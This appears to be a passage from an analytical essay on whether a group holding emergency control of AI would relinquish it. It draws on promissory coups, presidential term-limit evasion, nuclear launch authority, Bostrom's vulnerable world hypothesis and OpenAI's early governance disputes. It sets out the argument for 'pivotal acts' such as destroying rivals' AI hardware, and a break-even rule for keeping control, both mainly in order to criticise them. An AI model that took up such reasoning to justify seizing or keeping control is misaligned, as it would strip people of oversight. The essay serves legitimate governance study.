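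Projection bias is the tendency to overestimate how much our future tastes will resemble our current ones. "Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility" shows that when people get used to a pleasure, this bias leads them to consume more as time passes than they had planned. Power might work the same way if holding it increases the taste for it, so that a leader who planned to leave after three years keeps deciding to stay longer. That is an assumption, because the experiments on the control premium measured how much people valued control over a short period, not whether they valued it more the longer they had it. A leader exhausted by the first weeks of a crisis may be especially prone to the bias, since they may assume they will always want to leave the job.

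### Coup leaders who promised elections

Military coups resemble emergency control of AI in that a small group quickly takes exceptional power, claims it had no alternative and often describes its rule as temporary. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) calls it a "promissory coup" when plotters remove an elected government and publicly promise to hold elections and restore democracy.

These promises used to be less common. Bermeo's list, *Types of Coups in Democracies, 1958–2014*, classifies each successful coup against a democracy by the formal statement its leaders made after taking power. The leaders promised a return to democracy in 8 of the 22 coups up to 1989, and in 11 of the 13 from 1990 to 2014.

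Her essay traces what happened after twelve promissory coups between 1990 and 2012. One was the 2000 coup in Fiji, although she lists no promise for it.

| What followed | Coups |
|---|---|
| The coup makers held no election | Haiti 1991 |
| The coup leader won | Gambia 1994, Fiji 2006 |
| An ally or favourite of the coup makers won | Fiji 2000, Honduras 2009, Madagascar 2009, Mali 2012 |
| Opponents of the coup won | Lesotho 1994, Niger 1996, Pakistan 1999, Thailand 2006, Guinea-Bissau 2012 |

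Honduras held an election five months after its coup, while Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji (after its 2006 coup) took more than six years to hold one that Bermeo counts. Yahya Jammeh, who led the Gambian coup, organised sham elections in the meantime.

Bermeo does not report how many coup leaders ran for office. Jammeh and Frank Bainimarama of Fiji both ran and won, but others may have run and lost, or won elections that she does not mention. Some leaders had no need to run. In Madagascar, neither the coup leader nor the president he had ousted could run, so each had a surrogate run instead, and the coup leader's surrogate won.

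Whether these leaders kept their promises depends on what the promise was. If holding any election was enough, the coup makers kept their promise in 11 of the 12 cases. If power had to pass to their opponents, they kept it in 5, and that count is generous because it includes two leaders who did not leave by choice. In Niger, the coup leader Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara claimed victory in a widely disputed election in 1996, and his own guards killed him in 1999, months before the election that Bermeo counts. Pervez Musharraf of Pakistan resigned in 2008 to avoid impeachment.

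Twelve cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and no dataset appears to record whether coup leaders kept specific promises, such as leaving by a given date or staying out of the election. Elections also usually didn't bring the better democracy that coup leaders had promised. Of the countries Bermeo discusses, only Lesotho saw a substantial improvement in political and civil rights.

### Why elections became more common

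Larger studies count elections after all kinds of coups, including those against dictators, whether or not anyone had promised a vote. In *Putsch for Democracy* (2008), Goemans and Marinov found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1990 kept their leaders in power durably, while most of those between 1991 and 2001 led to competitive elections within five years. The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012) reports that two-thirds of coups after 1991 were followed by elections within five years. In a 2011 draft, *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov again found that most coups after 1990 led to competitive elections, and they argue that international pressure is crucial to whether a vote comes early.

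*A coup for democracy?* (Goemans, 2014) attributes much of the change to foreign money. After the Soviet Union collapsed, poor countries lost a major source of aid, and the European Union and later the United States began to withhold aid from new regimes that did not quickly schedule elections. Coup leaders who relied on this aid had to comply or risk being unable to pay their troops. General Salou Djibo of Niger scheduled and held elections after his 2010 coup, but only once he had secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. This fits the evidence that fear of punishment keeps leaders in office.

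The prospect of having to hold an election may also deter some people from attempting a coup. Goemans argues that plotters whose preferred policies are closer to the typical voter's than to the current ruler's can expect to be better off after an election, while those closer to the ruler would do better to leave the government alone. Consistent with this, Goemans and Marinov found fewer coups after 1992. The rising share of coups that led to elections may therefore reflect a change in who attempts them, and does not show that coup leaders became more honest.

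Holding an election can also help coup leaders justify both their rule and how they came to power, which Grewal and Kureshi (2018) point out in *How to sell a coup* that they have to do. Using data on military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014, they argue that leaders who overthrew an elected government are less likely to hold elections than other coup leaders, unless they have ties to US military aid. One possible reason is that an election reminds people of the result these leaders overturned, whereas a leader who removed a dictator can present an election as the purpose of the coup.

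This seems to conflict with Bermeo's cases, in which almost all the leaders had removed elected governments and later held votes. But her twelve coups all took place after 1989 and came with a promise, whereas much of Grewal and Kureshi's data comes from the Cold War, when few such leaders made one. Foreign pressure matters in both accounts. Thyne and Hitch (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, similarly argue that how outside powers react influences whether coup leaders move towards democracy or authoritarian rule.

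A government with emergency control of AI might be rich enough not to need aid, and countries that could otherwise have pressured it might depend on its AI systems. The two-thirds figure is therefore weak evidence of what such a government would do.

### Mali: a promise kept

Amadou Toumani Touré of Mali left power roughly as promised. In March 1991, after the dictator Moussa Traoré's troops shot demonstrators, soldiers led by Touré arrested Traoré. Touré headed a transitional committee of officers and civilians, and a national conference drafted a new constitution. He did not run in the 1992 presidential election, and that June he handed power to its winner, Alpha Oumar Konaré. Goemans and Marinov contrast Mali with Greece, where army officers seized power in 1967 and stayed for seven years.

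Touré had good reasons to leave besides his promise. Crowds had just helped bring down one ruler and could have turned on another, and Mali depended heavily on foreign aid. Keeping his promise may also have been his best route back to power, because his conduct in 1992 gave him a reputation for integrity. He retired from the army, won the presidency in 2002 and governed for almost two full terms, until other officers overthrew him weeks before an election he was not standing in.

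### Ghana: power returned and taken back

Jerry Rawlings, a Ghanaian air force officer, was on trial for a failed mutiny when junior soldiers freed him in June 1979 and made him head of a new military council. The previous military government had already scheduled elections for that month, and Rawlings let them go ahead. His council had eight senior officers shot, including three former heads of state. After less than four months, he handed power to the elected president, Hilla Limann.

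On the last day of 1981, Rawlings overthrew Limann. Bermeo classifies this coup as one that proclaimed "revolutionary army rule" and did not promise elections. Rawlings governed for eleven years before winning a multiparty election in 1992, and he won another in 1996. The constitution barred him from a third term, and he left office in January 2001 after his party's candidate lost.

Rawlings is hard to classify as either someone who gives up power or someone who keeps it, and his circumstances probably mattered a great deal. In 1979 an election that would produce a successor was only days away, so he only had to avoid interfering. In 1981 he had just removed the person to whom he would have returned power.

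His first hand-over was also easy to reverse because he kept the loyalty of many soldiers. Someone who returned control of AI but kept the loyalty of its engineers would be in a similar position.

### Guinea: a promise broken in stages

Colonel Mamady Doumbouya overthrew Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, in September 2021. Condé was the country's first freely elected president, but he had used a new constitution to run for a third term in 2020. Doumbouya promised not to run for office and to return the country to civilian rule by the end of 2024, according to Vanguard's *Junta chief Doumboya elected Guinea president* (2025).

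He first let the deadline pass. In September 2025, voters approved a constitution that allowed members of the junta to stand and lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven. It also kept his main rivals out of the election. Cellou Dalein Diallo, a former prime minister, could not stand because he lived abroad, and Condé and another former prime minister were over the new age limit of 80. By then the authorities had banned protests, and opponents had faced arrest, trial or exile.

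Doumbouya ran against eight other candidates in December 2025 and won 86.72% of the vote, according to the election commission's initial results. The commission put turnout at 80.95%, but a movement for civilian rule claimed that a huge majority of Guineans had boycotted the vote. The Independent's *Guinea's Doumbouya is sworn in as president* reports that at his inauguration in January 2026 he described his mandate as "not a personal honor" but "a commitment to the Guinean people". He might have said this whether he had come to see staying as a duty or had planned to stay from the beginning.

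### Gabon: a promise without a date

General Brice Oligui Nguema seized power in Gabon on 30 August 2023, shortly after officials declared President Ali Bongo the winner of a disputed election. At his inauguration as interim president, he promised to hold "free, transparent and credible elections" and restore civilian rule, but set no date, according to TRT World's *Gabon junta names Bongo critic as interim prime minister*.

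Oligui Nguema had already said in a television address that the junta would move "quickly but surely" and that rushed elections could keep the same people in power, according to TRT World's *Gabon coup boss will avoid elections that 'repeat same mistakes'*. The main opposition group claimed that its candidate had won the August election and asked for a full count of the votes. If that claim was true, Oligui Nguema could have given power to a president who had already been elected.

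Oligui Nguema instead stood in a new election in April 2025 and won, officially with more than 90% of the vote. He was still president in August 2026, when Gabon marked the coup's third anniversary with a public holiday, according to PressAfrik's *Gabon* (2026). In a June 2026 interview reported in L'Union's *Gouvernance : Oligui Nguema défend son action et ses ambitions*, he ruled out founding a dynasty like that of the Bongos, who had ruled for more than 50 years.

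Doumbouya clearly broke his word, but it is harder to say whether Oligui Nguema did. He held an election less than two years after the coup, and in the vow TRT World reported, he did not say whether he would stand. His supporters can call him an elected civilian president, while his critics can say that civilian rule meant rule by somebody other than the general who led the coup. If a government took emergency control of AI and promised only to "restore normal oversight", people could have the same argument over whether it kept its word.

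Courts in Guinea and Gabon confirmed the election results. Asiedu argues in *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* that in doing so, judges turned military rulers into constitutional presidents without requiring genuine democracy.

### Presidents at the end of their terms

Most elected presidents take office knowing when they will have to leave. They may never have personally promised to go, but they accepted office under a constitution that limits their time in it. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveyed attempts since 2000 to get round these limits. It covered 234 incumbents in 106 countries, according to the University of Virginia School of Law.

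Versteeg and colleagues, quoted in Democracy Digest's *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*, write that about one-third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and about two-thirds of those succeeded. So of every nine presidents who reached their limit, roughly six left without a serious attempt to stay, one tried and failed, and two stayed on.

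The leaders who tried to stay in power past their term limits all looked for a legal way to do it. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia secured an amendment that allowed him a second term. Evo Morales of Bolivia got a sympathetic court to rule that the limit did not apply to him. Alberto Fujimori of Peru argued that his first term did not count because it had begun under an earlier constitution. Vladimir Putin of Russia became prime minister in 2008 while an ally served as president, and returned to the presidency four years later.

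Such methods let a president claim to be obeying the law. They also spread the decision among legislators, judges and voters, so no single step has to look like a broken promise. Doumbouya's new constitution worked in much the same way.

Versteeg and colleagues found that courts were mostly ineffectual at stopping presidents from overstaying, and more often approved the attempt than blocked it. One exception was Colombia's Constitutional Court, which in 2010 blocked a referendum that could have allowed President Uribe a third term. Versteeg and colleagues conclude that broad resistance movements may be a more effective defence. In Burkina Faso in 2014, for example, President Blaise Compaoré tried to remove the term limit that barred him from standing again. Protesters stormed and burned the parliament building on the day of the vote, and he fled the country.

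The two-thirds success rate applies only to presidents who decided to try. Many of the others may have left quietly because they expected to fail, so a typical president who tried would probably have a lower chance of success. The six in nine who left without a serious attempt were therefore not necessarily all content to go. Some may have loved power but faced a hostile legislature or colleagues who wanted the presidency for themselves.

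Term-limited presidents also had things most coup leaders lacked, including a fixed date for leaving office and an established way to choose a successor, so their better record cannot show that they were more honest. It does suggest that many people with great power leave when the rules are clear and others can defend them.

### Lies and changed minds

Some leaders who break a promise to leave never meant to keep it, while others meant it and later changed their minds. The experiments on self-prediction support the possibility that a leader promised sincerely but misjudged what they would do, since ordinary people misjudge their own future conduct even when they have little reason to lie. The experiments cannot show how many coup leaders made this mistake.

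Doumbouya, for example, may have planned in 2021 to become president and promised otherwise to keep foreign governments and the public calm. Or he may have intended to leave and changed his mind after three years of governing, perhaps because supporters urged him to stay or he thought nobody else could finish his projects. In both cases he would have made the same promise, missed the same deadline and given similar reasons. Private letters or diaries from that time could help distinguish the two, but few leaders leave any that outsiders can read. Leaders' later recollections are a poor substitute, because people tend to revise their principles to fit what they have done and may revise their memories too.

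Kept promises are just as hard to interpret. A leader who lied about planning to give up power may still have to leave because the money runs out or the army splits, and historians will then record a peaceful hand-over.

Foreign pressure makes sincere and insincere promises even harder to tell apart, because it gives insincere leaders a reason to promise. Suppose that half of all coup leaders intend to leave, and that all of them promise to. If only a quarter of the other leaders also promise, 80% of the promises are sincere. If donors start to cut off aid to anyone who makes no promise, and nine-tenths of the other leaders now make one, the sincere share falls to about 53%. A promise was therefore probably better evidence of a leader's intentions during the Cold War, when most coup makers made none, than it is today.

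Early conduct might offer clues about whether a leader planned to stay from the start. A leader with that plan has reason to weaken rivals in the first months and to avoid naming a handover date, while one who changes their mind later has less reason to do either early on. But a sincere leader may also ban protests because of real disorder, or refuse to name a date because nobody knows how long the work will take. Doumbouya did name a date, and the early rules of his transition barred military leaders from standing for election, yet he stayed.

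Even if outsiders could tell the two kinds of leader apart, they would need different safeguards against each. Careful selection could keep out some liars, but it would do little about a leader who was honest at the time and changed later. To guard against that, others would need arrangements they could enforce, made before the leader changed. Someone who sincerely expects to leave has little selfish reason to refuse such arrangements, because they expect that nobody will have to use them. They might still refuse because they fear having to leave before the danger is over.

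## The argument that existential stakes justify keeping control

Existential-stakes reasoning is the argument that a leader must keep control because giving it up might lead to human extinction or an equally permanent loss. An honest leader who doesn't love power could accept this argument, and may be right that the danger isn't over.

### Why the danger might not pass

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument much of its theoretical support in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

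Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them.

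Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a population of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them. In other examples, the danger comes from states that gain by attacking first. In a note, he applies similar reasoning to AI. The leading developer in a race to build superintelligent machines might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

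A vulnerability lasts until people find an affordable defence, so if no defence is possible, it is permanent. This possibility is the best reason for someone with emergency control of AI to keep that control. Suppose widely known methods and ordinary chips are enough to build an uncontrollable AI system, and nothing can stop it once it is running. Then letting everyone build what they like will never be safe, and cheaper chips may make the danger worse every year.

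Waiting for better institutions might not help soon either. Bostrom notes that the superpowers lived in fear of nuclear annihilation for decades and still achieved only limited disarmament. Treaties can take decades to negotiate, while a new technology might give only hours or days of warning. He therefore argues that a general defence would need both strong global governance and policing that can intercept almost any attempt at mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. Under the hypothesis, one superpower could in theory provide the governance by becoming dominant enough to impose its scheme on everyone else.

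But Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should do this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the case against surveillance and world government, and warns that this does not mean the case is weak. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way, and even an unused surveillance system would make oppression more likely. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and stresses the dangers of relying too heavily on governance.

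### Decisive acts

Other writers expect the danger to be temporary. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that humanity was living in the "hinge of history", a dangerous period that might last a few centuries, until people could live independently on other planets. AI safety researchers speak of an acute risk period, when somebody might build a catastrophic AI system and nobody can reliably prevent it. This period could be much shorter than Parfit's.

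A decisive act, usually called a pivotal act, is a single large intervention meant to end that period. The AI researcher Andrew Critch sets out the argument for such acts in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), in order to refute it. According to the argument, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work) could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values. Even if the first group to build AGI aligns it, a later group probably won't. The first group should therefore use its AI to destroy every other group's hardware, for example with drones carrying small electromagnetic weapons.

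A group that destroyed chips in one decisive act would soon have a permanent job, even though it might seem free to leave once the act was done. People would still know how to make chips, and they would rebuild the factories unless someone kept watching and was ready to act again.

### The rule and its break-even point

The reasoning can take the form of a simple rule. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, p_r its probability if the holder returns control, p_k its probability if the holder keeps control, and c the ordinary cost of keeping it, such as public resentment and lost research. The holder stays if

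(p_r − p_k) × L > c

In an invented example, L is 1,000,000 and c is 100, in any unit that measures how bad an outcome is. The two sides are equal when p_r − p_k is 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.01 percentage points. Under the rule, a leader who thinks that returning control would raise the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 2.02% should stay.

That difference is very small. Almost anyone who has run a dangerous system for years will believe they are at least that much more careful than a newcomer, and people in power may overrate themselves by far more. Even if public anger made c ten times larger, the break-even point would still be only 0.1 percentage points.

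The rule also sets no date for giving up control. As long as L stays large and the leader remains slightly more confident in their own care than in anyone else's, the rule can justify staying indefinitely, even if the leader sincerely reconsiders the question every year.

The argument can work without counting billions of future lives. Fifteen per cent of the present population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, is about 1.2 billion people. Reducing the chance of their deaths by 0.01 percentage points would save 120,000 lives on average, which is a serious reason to put up with a good deal of resentment.

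For a leader who does count future generations, the size of L depends on how long the danger lasts. If the chance of extinction is r in every century, the expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is (1 − r)/r, which is 4 if r is 20% and 99 if r is 1%. Anyone who claims that the danger is both high and permanent must therefore accept that the expected future is fairly short, which limits the loss from cutting it off now. L can be enormous only if the danger falls at some point. A leader who says that it will fall should be able to describe what that would look like. If they say that it will fall only under their own rule, they are asking for permanent power, whatever they have promised.

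### The risk of permanent misrule

The rule counts the ordinary cost of keeping control but omits an extraordinary one. The holder, or whoever inherits the position, might become a tyrant whom nobody can remove. Let q be the probability that continued control becomes permanent misrule, and T the loss if it does. The holder should now stay only if

(p_r − p_k) × L > c + q × T

Suppose keeping control reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, ten times the break-even difference in the first example. The benefit is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. If q is 1% and T is 500,000, the loss is 100 + 5,000, or 5,100, so the leader who looked clearly right to stay should now leave. With these numbers, staying is justified only if the chance of permanent misrule is below 0.18%.

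T already falls under some definitions of existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition covers severe, permanent damage to humanity's potential as well as extinction, so it could include a tyranny that no one can remove. A holder who uses this definition has to include their own possible misrule in p_k, because the definition applies no matter who causes the catastrophe.

The holder can fairly reply that the recipients could become tyrants too. In that case, q should be the extra risk of misrule from keeping control. If the chance of misrule is 1% under the holder and 0.9% after a hand-over, the difference is 0.1 percentage points and the loss from staying falls to 100 + 500, or 600. That is less than the benefit of 1,000, so the holder stays. The outcome depends on who would receive the power. A hand-over to one ambitious general might leave the risk of misrule unchanged, while dividing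 power among several institutions that can block each other should reduce it.

The holder might also argue that waiting keeps more options open, since control kept this year can be returned next year, but may be impossible to recover if returning it proves a mistake. This is a sensible reason for a short delay when important information is about to arrive. But it assumes that the holder will still be willing to leave next year and that others will still be strong enough to receive the power. If holding power makes the holder want it more, or if the recipients weaken, waiting also closes off options.

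### Who supplies the numbers

In an emergency of this kind, the holder would probably estimate all of these quantities, or choose the people who do. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticises a milder version of this problem in physics, where the managers of experimental facilities choose the scientists who decide what risk of catastrophe is acceptable. These scientists may be sincere, but their standards may not match those of the public or of risk specialists.

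Outsiders might be unable to check the figures. In Bostrom's example of the easy nuclear bomb, a government that banned the relevant physics could not fully explain why without teaching people how to build the bomb. An agency in charge of AI could give the same reason for secrecy whether or not its evidence was good.

Experts' calculations can also be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The bomb produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound, so the figure is suspect when the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the probability itself.

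The same problem affects a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the holder's reasoning is sound and keeping control reduces the risk by 0.1 points, and a 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed and concentrating the systems in one place raises the risk by 1 point. On average, keeping control then raises the risk by 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.01 points.

Doubt about the figures does not automatically favour leaving, though. Ord and colleagues were mainly worried about reassuringly low estimates, and an outsider's argument that the danger has passed may be flawed too. Beard (2020) reports that people who work on existential risk often rely on figures from poorly applied methods even though better ones exist. That is a reason to distrust precise numbers from either side, including those needed to apply a rule that depends on hundredths of a percentage point.

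Experience may not correct the holder's estimates either. After several quiet years, a leader can reasonably decide that their own management is safer than they had feared, and so lower p_k. But they never see what would have happened if they had handed over control, so they may leave p_r unchanged. If they started with 3% for returning control and 2% for keeping it, and then cut the second figure to 1%, the apparent benefit of staying doubles from one percentage point to two. Each safe year can therefore seem to the leader like proof that control is needed, although it may also be a reason to lower p_r.

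Someone who keeps power to prevent a disaster can treat calm as proof that their control works. They can also treat a near-disaster as proof that the threat is real and their control is still necessary. If they would do both, no evidence could persuade them to give up control.

### Critics and replies

Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that a later project would probably cause it if the world let every project continue. He denies that the first successful group must therefore stop the others by force. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it builds AGI, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology, so the company does not have to make every judgment alone.

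He also argues that merely planning a decisive act does harm. A team that expects to attack its competitors will attract people who distrust outsiders, and as it grows, its members may start to distrust each other. Competitors who learn of the plan will fear for their property and even their safety, and may race harder and take more risks. If the team obtains a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can respond.

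Critch's argument is mainly about who should use force. He agrees that humanity should be able to destroy the hardware behind a runaway AI system, but he does not want AI developers to plan this. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that many people and institutions could together bring about the change that others expect from a single act. This would require more coordination but might require less extreme risk-taking.

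Several readers replied that Critch was too optimistic about outsiders. One wrote that supporters of decisive acts imagine a world like the present one, in which most organisations are not worried about extinction from AI, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. According to a comment on the follow-up, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the public does not currently regard decisive acts as acceptable, and doubts that Critch's alternative avoids the problem. Another reader questioned the premise that both sides shared, arguing that a safe and advanced AI system might protect people by developing vaccines or deterring attacks, without shutting down anyone's project.

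If Yudkowsky is right, a group might have to take control without broad consent, but it would not follow that the group must keep control without it. Failure to persuade people before the emergency is a weak excuse for not trying afterwards. It is much easier to persuade a parliament that a danger exists once the emergency has happened, and a group with years of evidence and the world's best AI systems has far better means of persuasion than a worried researcher had in 2022.

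*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that research on existential risk has not dealt adequately with the dangers of exceptional actions taken to prevent catastrophes. It also argues that the field's moral and empirical assumptions may be especially open to misuse by people who treat risks as matters of national security. The 2024 version objects that the dominant approach defines existential risk as the loss of vast amounts of future value, which relies on ethical views most people do not hold, even though researchers often speak for humanity as a whole. Cremer and Kemp want a more diverse field and more democratic policy recommendations.

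Their objection applies most directly to L. A leader who believes that trillions of future lives are at stake will use a far larger L than a public that mainly cares about its children and grandchildren, and so will have a lower break-even point. A defender can answer that 1.2 billion deaths are enough to make the argument work, and that unpopular views can be true. But under the first answer the leader still estimates p_r and q, and the second gives no reason why the leader's moral views should bind everybody else.

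Luke Kemp has also criticised the emergency powers that governments took during the COVID-19 pandemic. *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), announced a radio interview with him on the subject and described the concern that exceptional rules could become normal. Elsewhere he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to one source, which CSER quotes as "secretive, unchecked, power". On this view, someone who holds emergency powers reproduces the conditions that cause catastrophes.

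Most governments eventually lifted their pandemic lockdowns, so emergency powers do not always last. But those governments published infection figures, and many faced courts and elections. Someone with emergency control of AI would have no equivalent of a daily case count to show that the danger was falling, and perhaps nobody could require one.

In *The Hinge of History* (2021), the philosopher Peter Singer warns that focusing on extinction can make present problems seem almost insignificant and provide a reason for almost anything, even extreme harm, that improves humanity's odds of survival. Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history to justify their crimes, although Marx never imagined a regime that would terrorise people in his name. Singer does not accuse current writers on extinction of wanting atrocities. He recommends reducing the risk in ways that also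 help people alive now, such as improving education and relieving poverty.

Readers of a forum copy of Singer's essay raised two main objections. One was that any moral view that ranks problems by importance, including Singer's own concern for the billions of animals on farms, could justify atrocities. The other was that poverty relief is unlikely to reduce the risk of extinction as much as work aimed directly at that risk. One reader also suggested an overriding rule against committing an atrocity, even to prevent a worse one. Another replied that inaction can be atrocious too, as when rich countries failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda.

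Prindle Institute (2022) supports Singer's conclusion and presents it as an answer to the charge that concern for the distant future leads to fanaticism. It argues that spreading good values and building fairer societies may make future people better able and more willing to handle crises. Singer's advice is less useful for restraining a benevolent holder of power. Someone who used the most capable AI systems to cure diseases and end poverty would be helping people alive now, as Singer recommends, and could give this as another reason to stay in power. A fixed prohibition, such as never postponing a promised election, would restrain that person more than a rule about helping present people.

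### One person's authority over nuclear weapons

The president of the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, an authority that also grew out of an emergency. Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project had justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom notes that they kept working after Germany's defeat. Many later favoured international control of atomic energy, but by then they no longer controlled the decisions.

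The president's personal control over nuclear weapons began partly as a restraint that kept generals from starting a nuclear war on their own. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman told the military not to drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. In 1948 his administration adopted a policy that reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for the president.

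Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States in about half an hour, speed became the main rationale for the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. An attack might destroy American missiles, or kill the president, before Congress could meet. *Yes, the President Could Actually End Civilization and Nobody Could Stop It*, on the blog Collapse2050, gives the usual account of the resulting system, in which the defence secretary helps verify that the order is real but cannot veto it. It says a launch takes less than 15 minutes, while the cabinet would need hours or days to remove a president from office. The executive branch argues that deterrence is too important to make the president wait for a vote.

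Below the president, nobody is allowed to act alone. Freethought Blogs' *checks on the presidents ability to fire nuclear weapons* (2021) recounts that missile officers worked in pairs and both had to turn their keys at the same time. Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for this work in the 1970s, was satisfied with those checks, but the Air Force discharged him after he asked what checks applied to the president.

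The argument from existential stakes is strongest for the president's authority to respond to an incoming attack. If requiring a second signature might delay retaliation too long, an enemy could be more tempted to strike, and even a small increase in that temptation matters when the loss would be so great. But the authority also covers first use, when the United States has not suffered a nuclear attack and there may be days to consult. In 2016 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to require a congressional declaration of war before a nuclear first strike. They reintroduced it in later years, but it did not pass. Opponents say that allies depend on the threat of first use and that such a limit might make enemies stop believing it. The president has kept this authority while the justification for it has shifted from restraining generals to responding quickly and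 then to keeping threats credible.

Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the bomb expanded presidential power far beyond nuclear decisions because it brought secrecy and a permanent state of readiness. Elaine Scarry objects in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons bypass both Congress's power to declare war and the consent of the population. A conventional war needs huge numbers of soldiers, who can refuse to fight, whereas a nuclear war needs very few people. AI systems that did the work of soldiers would remove the same check.

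There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but experts still disagree about whether the arrangement is safe, even after decades of study and the opening of secret archives. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding a nuclear war, while Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability of war was always very low. John F. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two.

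Formal control by one person also doesn't guarantee that the person stays in control. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that during much of the Cold War, American leaders had delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch. An estimate of q therefore has to account for people who might seize the position as well as the person who now holds it.

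American presidents have handed this authority to their successors on schedule, even after bitter elections, but none of them returned any of it to Congress by doing so. Someone leading the response to an AI emergency could likewise keep a promise to step down on a set day, yet pass exclusive control to the next director instead of returning it to the public.

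## Promises about the control of AI

The people who run the leading AI companies are among those who could take emergency control of AI, though nobody has done so. Several of them have promised to limit their own control of the technology. Lawsuits have made public some of what they wrote to each other in private, a kind of record that coup leaders rarely leave.

### Musk's offer to share control

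OpenAI's founders discussed limits on control before the organisation existed. In November 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that the bylaws would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published this e-mail and many others while Musk was suing it. The company chose which messages to publish, but ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the most important one from the court case.

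By the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for computing. Musk wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive. In September he proposed a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would appoint four directors, and the common shareholders would elect three, in practice Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The board would then grow to 12 or, more likely, 16 members. At 16, Musk's four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called the least he would be comfortable with.

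This was a promise to give up power, but Musk's rules would have let him keep that power. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could block a candidate. Musk's appointees would have held four of the first seven seats and could have stopped the board from growing, preserving his majority for as long as he liked. He did not expect this to matter, because in his experience sensible boards almost never split over a decisive vote.

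On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control of AGI. They feared he would keep that control "despite current intent to the contrary", though they did not accuse him of lying. They based this fear on how he had negotiated. He had said he did not want to control the final AGI and hated being a chief executive, yet he insisted on the title so that everyone would know he was in charge.

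Sutskever and Brockman also disagreed with Musk that their ability to leave was a strong safeguard. He had called it their greatest power, but they replied that once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual. They had doubts about Altman too, because his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from challenging Musk's terms earlier.

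Musk ended the talks nine minutes after they sent the e-mail, and he left OpenAI's board the following February. He never had the control they feared, so nobody can know whether their prediction was right.

### The board that could dismiss Altman

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company governed by the original nonprofit. In 2023 Altman presented the nonprofit's board as a check on himself, telling Bloomberg, "The board can fire me; I think that's important" (quoted by Analytics India Magazine). He added that the board should eventually become democratic and include all of humanity. According to Fortune (2023), the directors did not answer to shareholders, and under OpenAI's charter their first duty was to humanity.

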